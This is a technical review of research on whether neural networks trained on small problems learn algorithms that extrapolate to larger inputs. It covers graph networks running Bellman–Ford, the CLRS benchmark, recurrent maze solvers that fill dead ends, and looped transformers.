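The proofs apply to networks in the *neural tangent kernel* regime, an idealization in which networks are infinitely wide, start from random weights and learn in infinitely small steps. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, a much better understood method that predicts from similarity to the training examples. The straight-line behaviour doesn't seem to be an artefact of the idealization, because it also appeared in experiments with ordinary networks, including MLPs with 64 to 512 units per layer.

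Xu and colleagues proved that the right architecture leads to correct extrapolation for only one of the three tasks, maximum degree. The proof covers a one-round GNN whose trainable modules are already linear, although they say the analysis extends to ReLUs. Their evidence for shortest paths and gravity is experimental, and guarantees for trained shortest-path networks came later. The theorem about linear functions requires training data that covers every direction, which is impossible for Bellman–Ford's addition step because distances and edge lengths are never negative. The networks still extrapolated in tests, where edge lengths were also positive.

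*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends proofs of exact learning to more graph algorithms. The proofs also rely on infinite network width, and the training sets contain encoded instructions for the algorithm instead of ordinary problems and answers.

The linear condition also concerns only what a network's MLPs have to learn, while a transformer must learn where to send information too. In *Positional Attention*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024) built a transformer whose attention weights depend only on token positions. It generalized better outside the training distribution than a standard transformer on tasks whose algorithm moves information by position alone. Both did poorly on tasks where the destination of information depends on content, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol and repeating what followed it.

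### An objection from comparing objects

Wang, Jamnik and Lio (2020), in *Extrapolatable Relational Reasoning with Comparators in Low-Dimensional Manifolds*, object to using sample complexity, the measure in the original theorem, as a guide to extrapolation. A network trained to identify the larger of two objects could reduce each object to a single number for its size and compare the two numbers, or it could store the answer for every training pair and look it up. Both methods may fit the training data easily, but the lookup has no answer for objects larger than any in training.

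The comparator module has the comparison method built in. It projects each object onto a single number, subtracts one number from the other, and passes the difference to a small MLP that outputs "smaller", "equal" or "larger". The experiment compared it with an ordinary MLP that received the features of both objects at once. It used images of simple shapes, with 60,000 training pairs from the lower part of an attribute's range and 20,000 test pairs from the upper part. On the test pairs, the comparator was right 94% of the time for size, against 80% for the MLP. It scored 79% against 66% for horizontal position, and 98% against 78% for colour intensity.

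In another task, networks had to find the largest number in a set. They trained on sets of up to 20 numbers between 0 and 100 and were tested on sets of up to 40 numbers between 100 and 200. Deep Sets, which processes each object separately before combining the results, had a mean squared error of 73 when it combined them by averaging and 0.51 when it took their maximum. This fits the linear condition well. A network with comparators had an error of 0.0015 without a built-in maximum. Comparators helped less on visual puzzles from a human intelligence test, each with eight possible answers. The comparator network got 25.9% of these right, and a similar network without comparators got 18.1%.

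The experiment relevant to this objection varied the number of training examples in the size task between 5,000 and 30,000. Wang and colleagues report that the number of examples a network needed to reach a given accuracy inside the training range did not indicate its accuracy outside it. They show this only as a graph, for two networks on one task. This is enough to show that the measure can fail, but it is thin evidence of how often it does.

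They propose a different measure of sample complexity. They cut off part of the distribution along a chosen attribute, such as the largest sizes, and train the network on M examples from what remains. The new sample complexity is the smallest M for which the network meets the original definition's limits on error and failure probability on the full distribution. For some networks no amount of truncated data would be enough, and M would be infinite. In their experiments, the network that learned better from the truncated data also extrapolated better. This is close to true by definition, because the measure already includes performance outside the training range. The measure is a sensible way to score extrapolation, but it can't be used to predict extrapolation from a network's structure.

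The linear condition is consistent with the objection's central point, that learning from few examples and extrapolating are separate problems. Unlike the new measure, it can be checked before training, by identifying which modules must learn a nonlinear function. Strictly speaking, the comparator fails this check, because its small MLP must learn when a difference counts as "equal". But objects of sizes 4 and 5 differ by as much as objects of sizes 1 and 2, so if the projection stays linear for larger objects, they give the MLP differences that were already in its training data. A nonlinear module therefore need not prevent extrapolation if the rest of the network keeps its inputs within the training range.

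The training data's coverage also helps explain why the comparator worked best with a single number per object. When Wang and colleagues projected objects onto two numbers, the training objects lay close to a line. The test objects were more scattered, and many fell in regions the training data didn't cover. Accuracy declined as the number of dimensions increased. Xu and colleagues had seen a similar failure when their training data left out some directions.

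The condition is harder to apply to the part of the network that processes the images, because nobody knows in advance which function of the learned features would be correct, or whether it is linear. In Bellman–Ford, by contrast, we know that a module should add the distance and length it receives. Wang and colleagues pretrained the image-processing part without labels, assuming that a visual system will already have seen the full range of objects, so the comparator had to extrapolate from features that were not entirely new. They attribute the weaker results for position to how well this part had learned to represent position.

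## Graph networks trained to run algorithms: guarantees and failures

Experiments gave the first evidence that a built-in minimum helps a network find shortest paths on larger graphs. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) later proved a related result in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*. If a graph network with a built-in minimum comes close enough to the lowest possible training loss on a small set of chosen graphs, it must carry out a fixed number of Bellman–Ford rounds on graphs of any size. The proof depends on the loss including a penalty for every nonzero parameter.

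### Pinning down Bellman–Ford

The simplest example is a network with one round and five parameters. It multiplies each neighbour's distance by one weight and the edge length by another, adds the two products and a constant, and takes the minimum over neighbours. It then multiplies the result by a third weight and adds a second constant. This is exactly one round of Bellman–Ford if the third weight times each of the first two equals 1 and the constants cancel out.

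Nerem and colleagues use eight training graphs, each a path of one or two edges. The network has two ReLUs, each either on or off, so it can behave in only four ways on these graphs. Eight graphs are enough to rule out every rule except the correct one. If every output on them is within ε/20 of the correct value, then on any other graph, an output whose correct value is x lies between (1 − ε)x − ε and (1 + ε)x + ε.

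A realistic network has thousands of parameters, and many settings of them would fit eight tiny graphs. The penalty brings this case back to the simple one. Suppose the network has L layers, each containing a message MLP and an update MLP with m layers of their own, and has to learn K rounds of Bellman–Ford. Its loss is

average error in the distances + η × (number of nonzero parameters)

where η sets the size of the penalty. The required training graphs are mostly short paths with chosen edge lengths.

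The proof first shows that N = mL + mK + K nonzero parameters are enough to carry out K rounds perfectly, and then that no network can fit the training graphs with fewer. One of these graphs is a single edge of length 1. Its two nodes differ only in their starting values, and their correct distances are 0 and 1. If any layer of an update MLP had only zero weights, both nodes would leave that layer in the same state and end with the same distance. Each of the m layers in each of the L update MLPs therefore needs a nonzero weight, which accounts for mL. To fit another of the graphs, K of the message MLPs must use both the neighbour's distance and the edge length. Each of these MLPs needs a nonzero weight in every layer and a second one in its first layer, which accounts for mK + K.

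The theorem requires ε < η < 1/(2MN), where M is the number of reachable nodes in the training set and ε is how far the loss is above its minimum. Each nonzero parameter adds η to the loss, so N of them add less than 1/(2M), the amount that an error of one half at a single node would add. Removing a necessary parameter reduces the loss by less than the resulting errors increase it, and an extra parameter adds η, which is more than the permitted ε. A network this close to the minimum must therefore have exactly N nonzero parameters.

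With so few, each round simplifies to

new distance of v = μ × minimum over u of [old distance of u + ν × length(u, v)]

Only the two numbers μ and ν remain to be determined for each round. The path graphs constrain them, because wrong values would produce visible errors on some path. Adding up the remaining errors gives the final bound. If d is the correct distance after K rounds, then on every graph

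(1 − Mε)d ≤ output ≤ (1 + Mε)d

With two rounds, two layers and two-layer MLPs, N is 10, so the theorem applies only when Mε is below 1/20 and guarantees an error of less than 5%. This guarantee is the same for a graph with ten nodes or a million. However, it covers only K rounds, and longer routes require running the network repeatedly, which compounds the permitted error. A chain of 100 nodes needs 99 rounds, or 50 passes of a two-round network, so an error of 5% per pass could grow to a factor of more than 11 (1.05^50). If the loss is close enough to its minimum to guarantee an error of at most 0.1% per pass, the bound after 50 passes is about 5%.

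### The same network without the penalty

In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues penalized the sum of the parameters' absolute values rather than the number of nonzero parameters, because gradient descent can't directly minimize a count that jumps instead of changing smoothly. Their penalty also pushes many parameters towards zero. They trained a two-layer network on two rounds of Bellman–Ford, once with this penalty and once without. The architecture was the same both times, with a built-in minimum and 64 hidden units in its MLPs.

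Both networks were tested on 200 graphs, including cycles, random graphs and complete graphs with up to 200 nodes. The final test error, a measure of relative error in the distances, was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. The weights of the penalized network also approached a sparse version of the algorithm. Its first layer multiplied distances and edge lengths by the same number a, and its second layer undid this by multiplying the incoming distances by 1/a. These weights are better evidence that the network runs Bellman–Ford than correct outputs alone.

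A second test used sparse random graphs with 1,000 nodes. It compared one pass, which covers two rounds, with three passes, which cover six:

| Training | One pass | Three passes |
|---|---|---|
| With penalty | 0.0035 | 0.0041 |
| Without penalty | 0.0183 | 0.0951 |

Both networks satisfy linear algorithmic alignment, so the large difference between them must come from training. The structure allowed the networks to represent the right solution, but on this small training set it was not enough for gradient descent to find it.

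The unpenalized network's error on a single pass was about the same at 100 nodes as at 1,000, so graph size alone did not increase it. The error grew when the network was applied repeatedly to its own slightly wrong outputs. But six rounds are far fewer than a long plan would need, and the training set was tiny. Earlier shortest-path networks with a built-in minimum had extrapolated well after training on 10,000 graphs, so a large and varied training set may provide some of the same benefit as the penalty.

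### How far the guarantees extend

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* extends the approach beyond Bellman–Ford. Its general theorem requires every possible input, whatever its size, to lie close to some training example under a suitable measure of distance. The error on a new input is then at most the sum of three parts: the network's error on the nearby example, the difference between the network's outputs on the two inputs, and the difference between their correct answers. Training makes the first part small, a penalty on the network's sensitivity limits the second, and the third is small if small changes to the input change the algorithm's output only slightly.

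The paper proves that a finite training set can cover graphs of unlimited size for networks that combine messages by a minimum, a maximum, an average or a suitably normalized sum. The result applies to a fixed number of Bellman–Ford rounds and to the knapsack problem with a bounded number of items but any capacity. Ordinary sums can make such coverage impossible. A network that sums can count a node's neighbours, and this count grows without limit in ever larger complete graphs, so no finite set of examples comes close to all of them.

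The general theorem proves that a suitable training set exists but gives no practical way to find it. For Bellman–Ford, the paper constructs one with only K + 1 paths and uses a penalty that gradient descent can minimize directly. This result requires the network to have exactly K layers, and the penalty's strength and the edge lengths in training must grow exponentially with K. The experiments covered two and three rounds. With the new penalty, the error stayed near 0.0033 on graphs of 64 to 1,024 nodes, compared with about 0.006 with the ordinary sum of absolute values as the penalty.

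Standard graph networks cannot solve some problems, however they are trained. They cannot compute shortest-path distances if the source isn't marked, or the total length of a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges that connects all nodes with the smallest total length.

*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* avoids compounding error. It trains many MLPs on the instructions that a single node must follow, written as strings of bits, and averages their outputs. A step function then turns each average into 0 or 1 before the node sends it to its neighbours. If every average is on the right side of the threshold, the rounded result is exactly right, so the next round starts with no error. The paper proves that, with infinitely wide MLPs, this network can learn breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman–Ford and, with high probability, execute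 them without a mistake.

The proof requires a limit on the number of neighbours per node. These three algorithms also need a distinct label for every node, so the number of bits per label limits the size of the graph. Thousands of MLPs may be required even for small settings, and it was practical to train networks only for message flooding, in which nodes pass a message on.

Neither this result nor the broader one explains when a network trained on ordinary problems and answers will learn the algorithm. The guarantees based on a low loss apply only if training reaches that loss, and they don't show that gradient descent will reach it.

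### The CLRS benchmark

Most experiments in this field use CLRS-30, a 2022 benchmark of thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. The algorithms cover sorting, searching, string matching and many graph problems, all represented as graphs. Networks train on inputs with at most 16 items and are usually tested on inputs with 64.

The benchmark also provides the algorithm's intermediate states, called *hints*. In breadth-first search, a hint can be the set of nodes reached so far. A network trained with hints applies the same module repeatedly and must predict the next hint after each step and the final answer at the end. This training is meant to teach the network the algorithm's update step, which it could then repeat more times on a larger input.

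Scores have risen quickly. *GraphIR* (2026) reports an average of 75.98% for Triplet-GMPNN, an earlier graph network that many papers use for comparison. *FloydNet* (2026) reached 96.64%, and the best result as of November 2026 is from Mohsenvand's *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026). In that paper, a single network trained on all thirty tasks averaged 97.20%, and separate networks for each task averaged 97.04%. Choosing between two kinds of network for each task raised the average to 97.98%, though Mohsenvand made some of these choices after seeing results.

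Both recent designs keep a state for every pair of items and update it through a third item, as Floyd–Warshall does when it checks whether a detour is shorter. Their success supports the idea that the right structure helps. It fits less well with the idea that networks need hints, because Mohsenvand used none, while ten of FloydNet's thirty scores come from training with them.

These averages can hide serious failures. The usual score is the share of individual predictions that are correct, but one wrong prediction can ruin a whole solution, as Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tackling GNARLy Problems*. If a network has to predict the previous node on each node's shortest path, a single error near the source can cut off every route that passes through the affected node. The paper reports that networks do far worse when a graph counts as solved only if the prediction for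 every node is correct.

The official tests also give little evidence about long plans. Mohsenvand notes that the shortest paths in the benchmark's Bellman–Ford test are only four to seven edges long. On a map of 250 towns where the farthest was 63 roads from the source, three runs of the network that had averaged 97.04% named the previous town correctly for only 58, 27 and 137 towns. A second kind of network got all 250 right in all three runs. It rebuilds its state in each round from the input and from yes-or-no comparisons, so it doesn't carry forward learned real numbers that could drift. But it also adds up route lengths by a fixed rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the yes-or-no states.

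### Discrete states

*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) centres its design on this kind of restriction. After every step, each node and edge must be in one of a small, fixed number of states. Two node states and two edge states are enough for breadth-first search. Each node also receives a message from exactly one neighbour, instead of a weighted mixture of messages from all its neighbours.

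Numbers such as edge lengths are kept separate from these states and affect a node's choice of neighbour only by breaking ties, for example by favouring the shortest distance among neighbours in equally important states. A separate part of the network can keep a number, increase it by one, or move it along an edge and add it. Addition is built in, so the network only has to learn when to add.

This network was trained on six graph problems, including breadth-first search, depth-first search and shortest paths, using graphs with at most 16 nodes. On test graphs with up to 1,600 nodes, every prediction was correct on all six problems in all five runs. For shortest paths on 80-node graphs, an ordinary graph network got 94.2% of nodes right, but it got every node right in only 3.3% of graphs. At 1,600 nodes, it got 84.5% of nodes right and no graph entirely right. Without the restriction to discrete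 states, the new network did no better than the ordinary ones.

Discrete states helped so much because rounding to the nearest permitted state removes small errors. A network with continuous states can enter a state slightly different from any in training, respond to it slightly wrongly, and pass the error on. A larger graph has more nodes, but they use the same set of permitted states. Choosing a single neighbour also prevents a failure of ordinary attention, whose weights spread more thinly as the number of neighbours grows.

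The researchers could check every combination of states and messages because there are so few. They confirmed that each one led to the correct next state and that the networks chose neighbours as intended, which proves that the trained networks are correct on graphs of any size. Unlike Nerem and colleagues, who infer correctness from a low loss, they inspected what the networks had learned and did not have to assume anything about how well training went.

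The design requires a lot of prior knowledge. The hints define the states, the network receives the correct state at every training step, and at test time it runs for as many steps as the real algorithm takes. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained it on breadth-first search without hints, it never reached a perfect validation score. The best networks used their k discrete states to label nodes by distance from the source, so they ran out of states and made errors at distances greater than k.

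### Correct on every hint, wrong on larger graphs

With continuous states, hints do not always determine what happens after the last training step. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi traced the mechanism in their six breadth-first search networks that reproduced every hint in training but marked nodes as reached too early on deep, dense graphs, a failure they call a *premature flood*.

Breadth-first search only needs to store which nodes it has reached. These networks also carried a hidden state of 128 numbers per node from one step to the next. The training graphs were so shallow that only 156 of their 61,200 nodes remained unreached after step five, so almost every later hint was "reached". Training therefore did not penalize a hidden state that slowly drifted towards "reached". In a large graph, however, most nodes should remain unreached for dozens of steps. The drift eventually crosses the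 threshold, and the network marks nodes as reached before the search gets to them.

Several interventions support this explanation. Resetting the hidden state every four steps, while keeping the record of reached nodes, repaired five of the six networks, but the sixth failed by step five. Hidden states also moved towards "reached" even at nodes too far from the source for the search to have affected them.

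The neighbour count triggered the failures by speeding up this drift. In one network, the flood began after 48 steps when the researchers set this input to the equivalent of about 13 neighbours, after 16 steps at about 15, and after two steps at 24. They also tested whether the hidden state was simply counting steps. None of the six networks met their criterion for counting, three met the criterion for drift, and three fell in between.

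When trained without the neighbour count, all 23 networks were exact on every test. Adding 200 deeper, denser graphs to the 6,000 in training also removed every failure. The hidden state could store information the algorithm doesn't use, but this led to failures only when an irrelevant input could change that information and the training data never penalized the change.

Removing the neighbour count did not always prevent failure, though. With the count removed and sums in place of averages over neighbours, 15 of 23 networks failed on the deep, dense graphs. Some of these floods and failures to spread were not fully explained, but sums grow with the number of neighbours, so they can also push a network outside its training range. This fits the theoretical result that ordinary sums can void the guarantee for graphs of any size.

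### A shortcut in insertion sort

In other cases, a network trained with hints barely learns to predict them. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the standard CLRS network on insertion sort, which builds a sorted list by moving one number at a time to its correct place. Over 1,000 training updates, the error in the final answer fell quickly, but the error in the hints hardly changed.

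They then took the part of the network that reads out the final answer and applied it to the intermediate states. At step four, it already produced a fully sorted list for 32 of the 64 test lists, each with 16 numbers. By step ten, it did so for 52. Insertion sort itself did not finish before step 14 on any of them.

The network could take this shortcut because every sorting method produces the same final list, so getting the answer right doesn't require insertion sort. Its architecture also connects every pair of numbers, so it could compare all pairs at once and place each number by counting how many are smaller, though the experiment doesn't identify the method it learned. The experiment does show that a network can receive the algorithm's intermediate states throughout training and still compute its answers in another way. It doesn't show whether the shortcut fails on longer lists, because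 these measurements used only the training length.

To prevent the shortcut, Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a network with discrete states for sorting. It connects each number only to its two neighbours in the list, receives the result of every comparison between them, and gives each position one of six roles in the algorithm. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 correctly.

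Insertion sort can start on the next number only when the current one has reached its place, and distant positions can't get this information from their neighbours. The network therefore has an extra node that collects information from the whole list and sends a summary to every position. When training included a label for this node showing whether the current number still had to move, the network sorted every list correctly. Without that label, it sorted none correctly, even at the training length. The extra node had the same connections and the same information in both versions, so providing a suitable place for the computation was not enough for the network to learn to do it there.

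## Running the same learned step for longer: maze solvers and looped transformers

A graph network trained on hints learns what each step should produce, and many such networks run at test time for the same number of steps as the real algorithm. Maze solvers usually have neither advantage. They train on pictures of mazes and their solutions, and have to learn a step that still works when repeated far more times than during training.

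### Why larger mazes need more rounds

Most maze networks are convolutional, meaning each layer computes a pixel's new values from the 3×3 patch around it. Information can therefore move only one pixel per layer. Whether a square lies on the path may depend on a dead end hundreds of squares away, so any network with a fixed number of layers fails once mazes are large enough.

A recurrent network avoids this limit by looping one block of layers with the same weights. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) showed that such networks can learn from small mazes and solve larger ones by running longer. The gain was modest at first, from 9×9 mazes to 13×13. These networks learned the repeated step in training, whereas the designers of value iteration networks fix its form in advance.

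Later versions use the following recurrence, where x is the maze, u the network's internal state, T the repeated block and P a few final layers that turn the state into a picture of the path:

u_k = T(u_{k−1}, x) for k = 1, …, K

answer = P(u_K)

K can be 30 in training and 3,000 at test time. In the 2021 networks, T received only u_{k−1}, and x was supplied only once, at the start.

### Overthinking

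If the network receives the maze x only once, its state has to carry the whole maze from round to round, and small distortions can build up. As the early networks ran for more rounds, their accuracy rose and then collapsed. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) called this collapse *overthinking* in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* and made two changes to prevent it.

The first, *recall*, supplies the maze again in every round, as in the formula above. The second, *progressive training*, changes where the training signal comes from. For each batch of mazes, the procedure picks a random number n and runs the network for n rounds. It treats the resulting state as a fixed starting point, runs k more rounds, where k is also random and n + k is at most 30, and adjusts the weights only for what happened in those k rounds. The network therefore has to improve states that may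 already contain errors. It also has little to gain from behaviour that works only in, say, round five. The full loss is

(1 − α) × loss after 30 rounds + α × loss after n + k rounds

with α = 0.01 for mazes.

After training only on 9×9 mazes, networks with both changes averaged 97% accuracy on 59×59 mazes. Networks with recall alone averaged 83%, and every network without recall failed. The best networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes at 201×201, and in 20 of the 26 failures only one of the 166,464 pixels was wrong. The networks also solved some 801×801 mazes after 20,000 rounds.

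How much each change mattered depended on the task. Another task was to output, at each position in a string of bits, whether the number of ones so far is odd. After training on 32-bit strings, networks with both changes solved 97% of 512-bit strings, while the earlier design solved none. Networks with recall alone reached the same accuracy but took about twice as many rounds. On chess puzzles, where harder problems use the same 8×8 board, only networks with both changes stayed accurate over many rounds. The accuracy of the others fell sharply after about 70 rounds.

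Two interventions on the state help explain why recall matters so much. Bansal and colleagues let a network work on a 13×13 maze for 50 rounds until it had solved it, then set its whole state to zero. With recall, the network rebuilt the solution. When they instead replaced the state with one from a different maze, networks with recall returned to the solution of the maze they were receiving as input. With recall, errors in the state don't have to accumulate, because the network can keep using the input to correct them.

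### Three ways to change a maze

These results concern larger mazes of the same kind. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of changing mazes in other ways. Two properties of the usual training set had gone largely unexamined. None of its 50,000 mazes contained a loop, so only one route connected any two squares, and the start was always a dead end, with a single open neighbour.

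They tested Bansal's best maze network and PI-Net, which Cem Anil and colleagues published in 2022. PI-Net uses a similar recurrence, but a solver looks directly for a *fixed point*, a state that another round would leave unchanged. Each network has about 780,000 parameters. They counted an answer as correct only if it was a shortest valid path.

The size test used 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, from 9×9 to 99×99. With 3,000 rounds, Bansal's network solved every maze. PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller mazes, but its accuracy fell above 59×59 and was the same after 1,000 rounds as after 3,000. More rounds never made either network less accurate, so neither showed overthinking.

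The second test kept the mazes free of loops but allowed the start to have several open neighbours. On 9×9 mazes, the accuracy of Bansal's network fell from 1.00 to 0.72 and that of PI-Net from 1.00 to 0.94. Accuracy was lower the more neighbours the start had, and extra rounds didn't help. The share of failures hardly changed as the mazes grew. Bansal's network had solved every 99×99 maze with a dead-end start, but it failed on more than a quarter of these 9×9 mazes, which were no larger than those in training. It failed because of the extra open neighbours at the start, which make the problem no harder for a person or a textbook algorithm.

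The third test added loops by removing each remaining wall with probability p. The accuracy of both networks dropped quickly, even at small values of p. Running Bansal's network beyond 30 rounds did not change its answers on these mazes, so it had settled on wrong answers rather than needing more rounds.

### Filling dead ends

The failures on loops suggest that the network had learned *dead-end filling*, a simple method for solving mazes. The method fills in every open square, other than the start and the goal, that has only one open neighbour. This can turn other squares into dead ends, so it repeats the step until nothing changes.

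Suppose a corridor has four squares, A, B, C and D, with the start at A and the goal at D. A side passage runs from B through X and ends at Y. In the first round, Y has only one open neighbour, so the method fills it. X is now a dead end, and the second round fills it too. The remaining squares, A, B, C and D, are the path. The number of rounds depends on the length of the longest dead-end branch, since all branches shrink at the same time. Larger mazes can have longer branches and so need more rounds.

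Removing the wall between Y and C connects the squares B, X, Y and C in a loop, so each has at least two open neighbours. The method then fills nothing and returns all six squares, although the shortest path has only four.

Bansal's network fails in this way, leaving loops in its answers. Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling and the network on 143,000 mazes of varying size and number of loops, all with dead-end starts. The two outputs were identical on 98.8% of the mazes, including wrong answers. Any two correct methods must agree on mazes without loops, so the evidence that the network uses dead-end filling comes from mazes where that method fails and the network returned the same wrong squares. PI-Net's answers often looked similar to those of dead-end filling but lacked parts of the path, so exact agreement was low.

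This is strong evidence of emulation, and there is also some evidence about the intermediate rounds. In the post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a researcher working with the AI safety organization FAR AI trained Bansal's design on 9×9 mazes, applied it to a 33×33 maze and plotted the output after every round. In the plots, negative values spread from the dead ends and positive values from the start and the goal. A junction seemed to stay unsettled until all but one of its branches were settled. It then became positive if any settled branch was positive, and negative otherwise. This reading rests on plots of a single maze, but it may help explain the failures with other starts. If positive values spread outward from the start, they could also enter wrong branches when the start has several exits, which could never happen in training. Dead-end filling solves mazes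 with such starts, so the network can't be running exactly that algorithm.

Dead-end filling suits a repeated convolutional block very well because it needs only one yes-or-no value per square and the values of its neighbours. This structural fit helped the network learn an iterative method that extends to huge mazes, but it didn't ensure that the method was a shortest-path algorithm. On mazes without loops, any method that finds a path finds the shortest one. Knutson and colleagues describe the failure as goal misgeneralization and suggest that such networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data.

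### Retraining on mazes with loops

An obvious remedy is to put loops in the training data. Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of Bansal's network on 9×9 mazes with different values of p. They did the same with IT-Net, a simpler fixed-point network they used instead of PI-Net, whose training code was hard to adapt. For comparison, they trained an ordinary convolutional network with 30 separate layers.

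Raising p from 0 to 0.01 sharply increased accuracy averaged over all test mazes, especially for Bansal's network. A 9×9 maze of this kind has 16 walls that could be removed, so at p = 0.01 about one training maze in seven contains a loop. Knutson and colleagues suggest that these examples push the network towards a different class of algorithm, though they couldn't identify one.

Alongside this improvement, the recurrent networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes as p increased. Bansal's network solved large loop-free mazes perfectly when trained only on loop-free mazes, but lost some of this ability when its training included loops. One plausible reason is that finding the shortest of several paths requires comparing lengths, which grow with the maze, whereas dead-end filling stores only yes-or-no values. Networks with discrete states had a similar advantage on graph algorithms,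 but nobody has tested this explanation on the maze networks.

The two recurrent designs ended up with nearly equal accuracy, despite different architectures and training methods. Knutson and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the training data mattered more than the choice of design. When the training mazes had no loops, though, Bansal's network was better on larger mazes and IT-Net was better on mazes with loops.

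Teaching networks a better algorithm directly did not avoid this trade-off in one study. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* reports an attempt to teach recurrent maze networks systematic search strategies step by step. The networks reproduced the strategies at test time, but they generalized worse than networks trained only on solutions. Their performance collapsed on mazes with a different layout of connections, the kind of change that Bansal's network also failed on.

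Knutson and colleagues also followed the internal state of Bansal and colleagues' networks from round 3,001 to round 3,400. It usually kept jumping between two points, in 79 of 100 mazes at 9×9 and in all 100 at 39×39, while the answers stayed correct. This disproved Bansal and colleagues' suggestion that the networks extrapolate because they converge to a fixed point and hold on to the solution. PI-Net always reached a fixed point and was less accurate on large mazes. Because a network's state may never settle, a program that waits for it to stop changing before reading the answer might wait forever.

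### What sharing weights adds to a transformer

A looped transformer applies the same recurrence to tokens instead of pixels, and sharing weights helps it even on problems with only two steps. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* trained transformers on 40,000 invented facts linking 2,000 entities, and on questions that combine two facts, such as "who is the spouse of the performer of this song?". It kept 5% of the facts out of all two-step training questions. Standard transformers with four or eight layers never learned to combine these held-out facts with each other, but a four-layer block applied twice did after long training.

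To combine two facts, a standard transformer has to look up the first in its early layers and the second in its later ones. If a fact appears in training only on its own, nothing pushes the network to also store it in the later layers. A looped transformer can look up both facts with the same weights. Graph networks need fewer training examples for much the same reason.

### Why extra loops help and then harm

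Transformers can overthink too, and *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* derives when this happens in a simplified model. The task is to decide which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected. The model's state is a table H with a row and a column for every node. H starts as P, a table that describes how something placed on a node would spread to its neighbours in one step. The product of m copies of P, written P^m, describes the spread after m steps.

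After training, a single number γ summarizes the effect of all the weights. The state after t loops is

H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E)

where E is a table with the same value in every cell. The power 3^t means that each loop triples the reach, as each layer does in Ye and colleagues' simplified transformer. If γ were exactly 1, the two E terms would cancel and more loops would only spread information farther.

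Training settles on a value slightly below 1. After the K loops used in training, information hasn't yet spread evenly through each connected part of the graph, and shrinking the graph-dependent term a little reduces the resulting error. But the shrinkage compounds with every further loop. Suppose the factor in front of the graph-dependent term is 0.98 after three loops (an invented figure). It falls to 0.57 after six loops, 0.18 after seven and 0.006 after eight. By then the table is almost uniform, and the model starts to predict connections between nodes in separate parts of the graph.

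Extra loops therefore help only within a certain range. The lower limit depends on how far information has to travel in the test graph, and the upper limit largely on the bias from training. In one demonstration, a block trained with three loops on separate paths of four nodes recovered every connection in paths of 16 nodes when it ran for six loops. It missed connections when it ran for too few loops and predicted nonexistent ones when it ran for too many.

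Let H now stand for the number of loops that the hardest training graphs require. Under some further conditions, the guaranteed number of useful extra loops grows in proportion to H × 3^(K−H), so each training loop beyond H roughly triples it. For very long paths, a block trained on paths of s nodes can handle paths of up to nearly s² nodes if it trained with no loops to spare, and up to nearly s⁴ nodes with one loop to spare.

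Training with more loops also makes learning harder. With the same amount of compute and the same starting point, models trained with up to four loops reached the optimum, while those trained with six or eight barely improved. Starting with γ closer to 1 largely solved the problem.

The theory models a transformer with no MLPs and a simplified form of attention, and it assumes unlimited training data and a symmetric starting point. The weight tables also have one row per node, so test graphs must have the same number of nodes as training graphs. The result therefore covers longer paths within a graph of fixed size, but not graphs with more nodes.

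### Keeping an answer after computing it

Other experiments suggest that the harm from extra loops depends heavily on what the models are trained to do. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave looped transformers the rules of a small machine with four to eight states and a list of up to 32 inputs, and had them name the machine's state and output after the last input. Training used one loop per input and checked only the last answer. On lists of 32 inputs, the models were always right at loop 32, but accuracy fell to 61% one loop later and to 22% at loop 64.

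The models computed the answer for the fifth input at loop five, the sixth at loop six, and so on, but their training didn't require them to keep an answer afterwards. Zhou and colleagues then changed only which answer they checked at the final loop, choosing one input at random per example instead of always using the last. A model might then need to keep the fifth answer for 27 loops. Accuracy on the last input at loop 64 rose to 99.8%.

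Varying the number of training loops also helped, raising accuracy at loop 64 from 30% to 86% for the same average number of loops. With an adaptation of progressive training, only one of three models learned the task, and its accuracy dropped to 27% by loop 96. When Zhou and colleagues kept the random stopping points but let the training signal reach every loop, all three models learned the task and kept 98% of their answers at loop 64. So in these transformers, the random stopping points helped and cutting off the training signal was harmful. This doesn't overturn the maze results, which came from a different architecture.

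They also found that an answer can be readable before later steps can use it. When they froze each position's state at the loop where its answer first appeared, accuracy on the last input fell from 100% to about 4%, even in models that kept their answers well. Freezing two loops later restored it. Bansal's maze network behaved similarly. It solved none of 32 mazes when every pixel was frozen as soon as its answer became final, but all 32 when the freeze came four rounds later.

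### Do correct long-range answers come from step-by-step computation?

*Beyond the Training Horizon* examines the internal computations of two looped transformers trained only on final answers. One receives the input again at every loop and runs for a number of loops matched to the problem's length. The other receives the input once and is trained with random numbers of loops. They differ in other details too, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of supplying the input again.

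In the main task, the networks start from an entity and follow a list of relations to other entities, with up to 11 steps in training. The first network keeps the current entity in one fixed place and selects the next relation in each loop. The second passes the entity along the list of relations, so each position holds the result of its own step.

Interventions confirmed that the networks use these intermediate results. When the researchers replaced the current entity in the first network with one from another example, the network applied the next relation to the replacement, including at steps beyond 11. So in this task, the networks reuse a learned step on longer chains, at least for a while.

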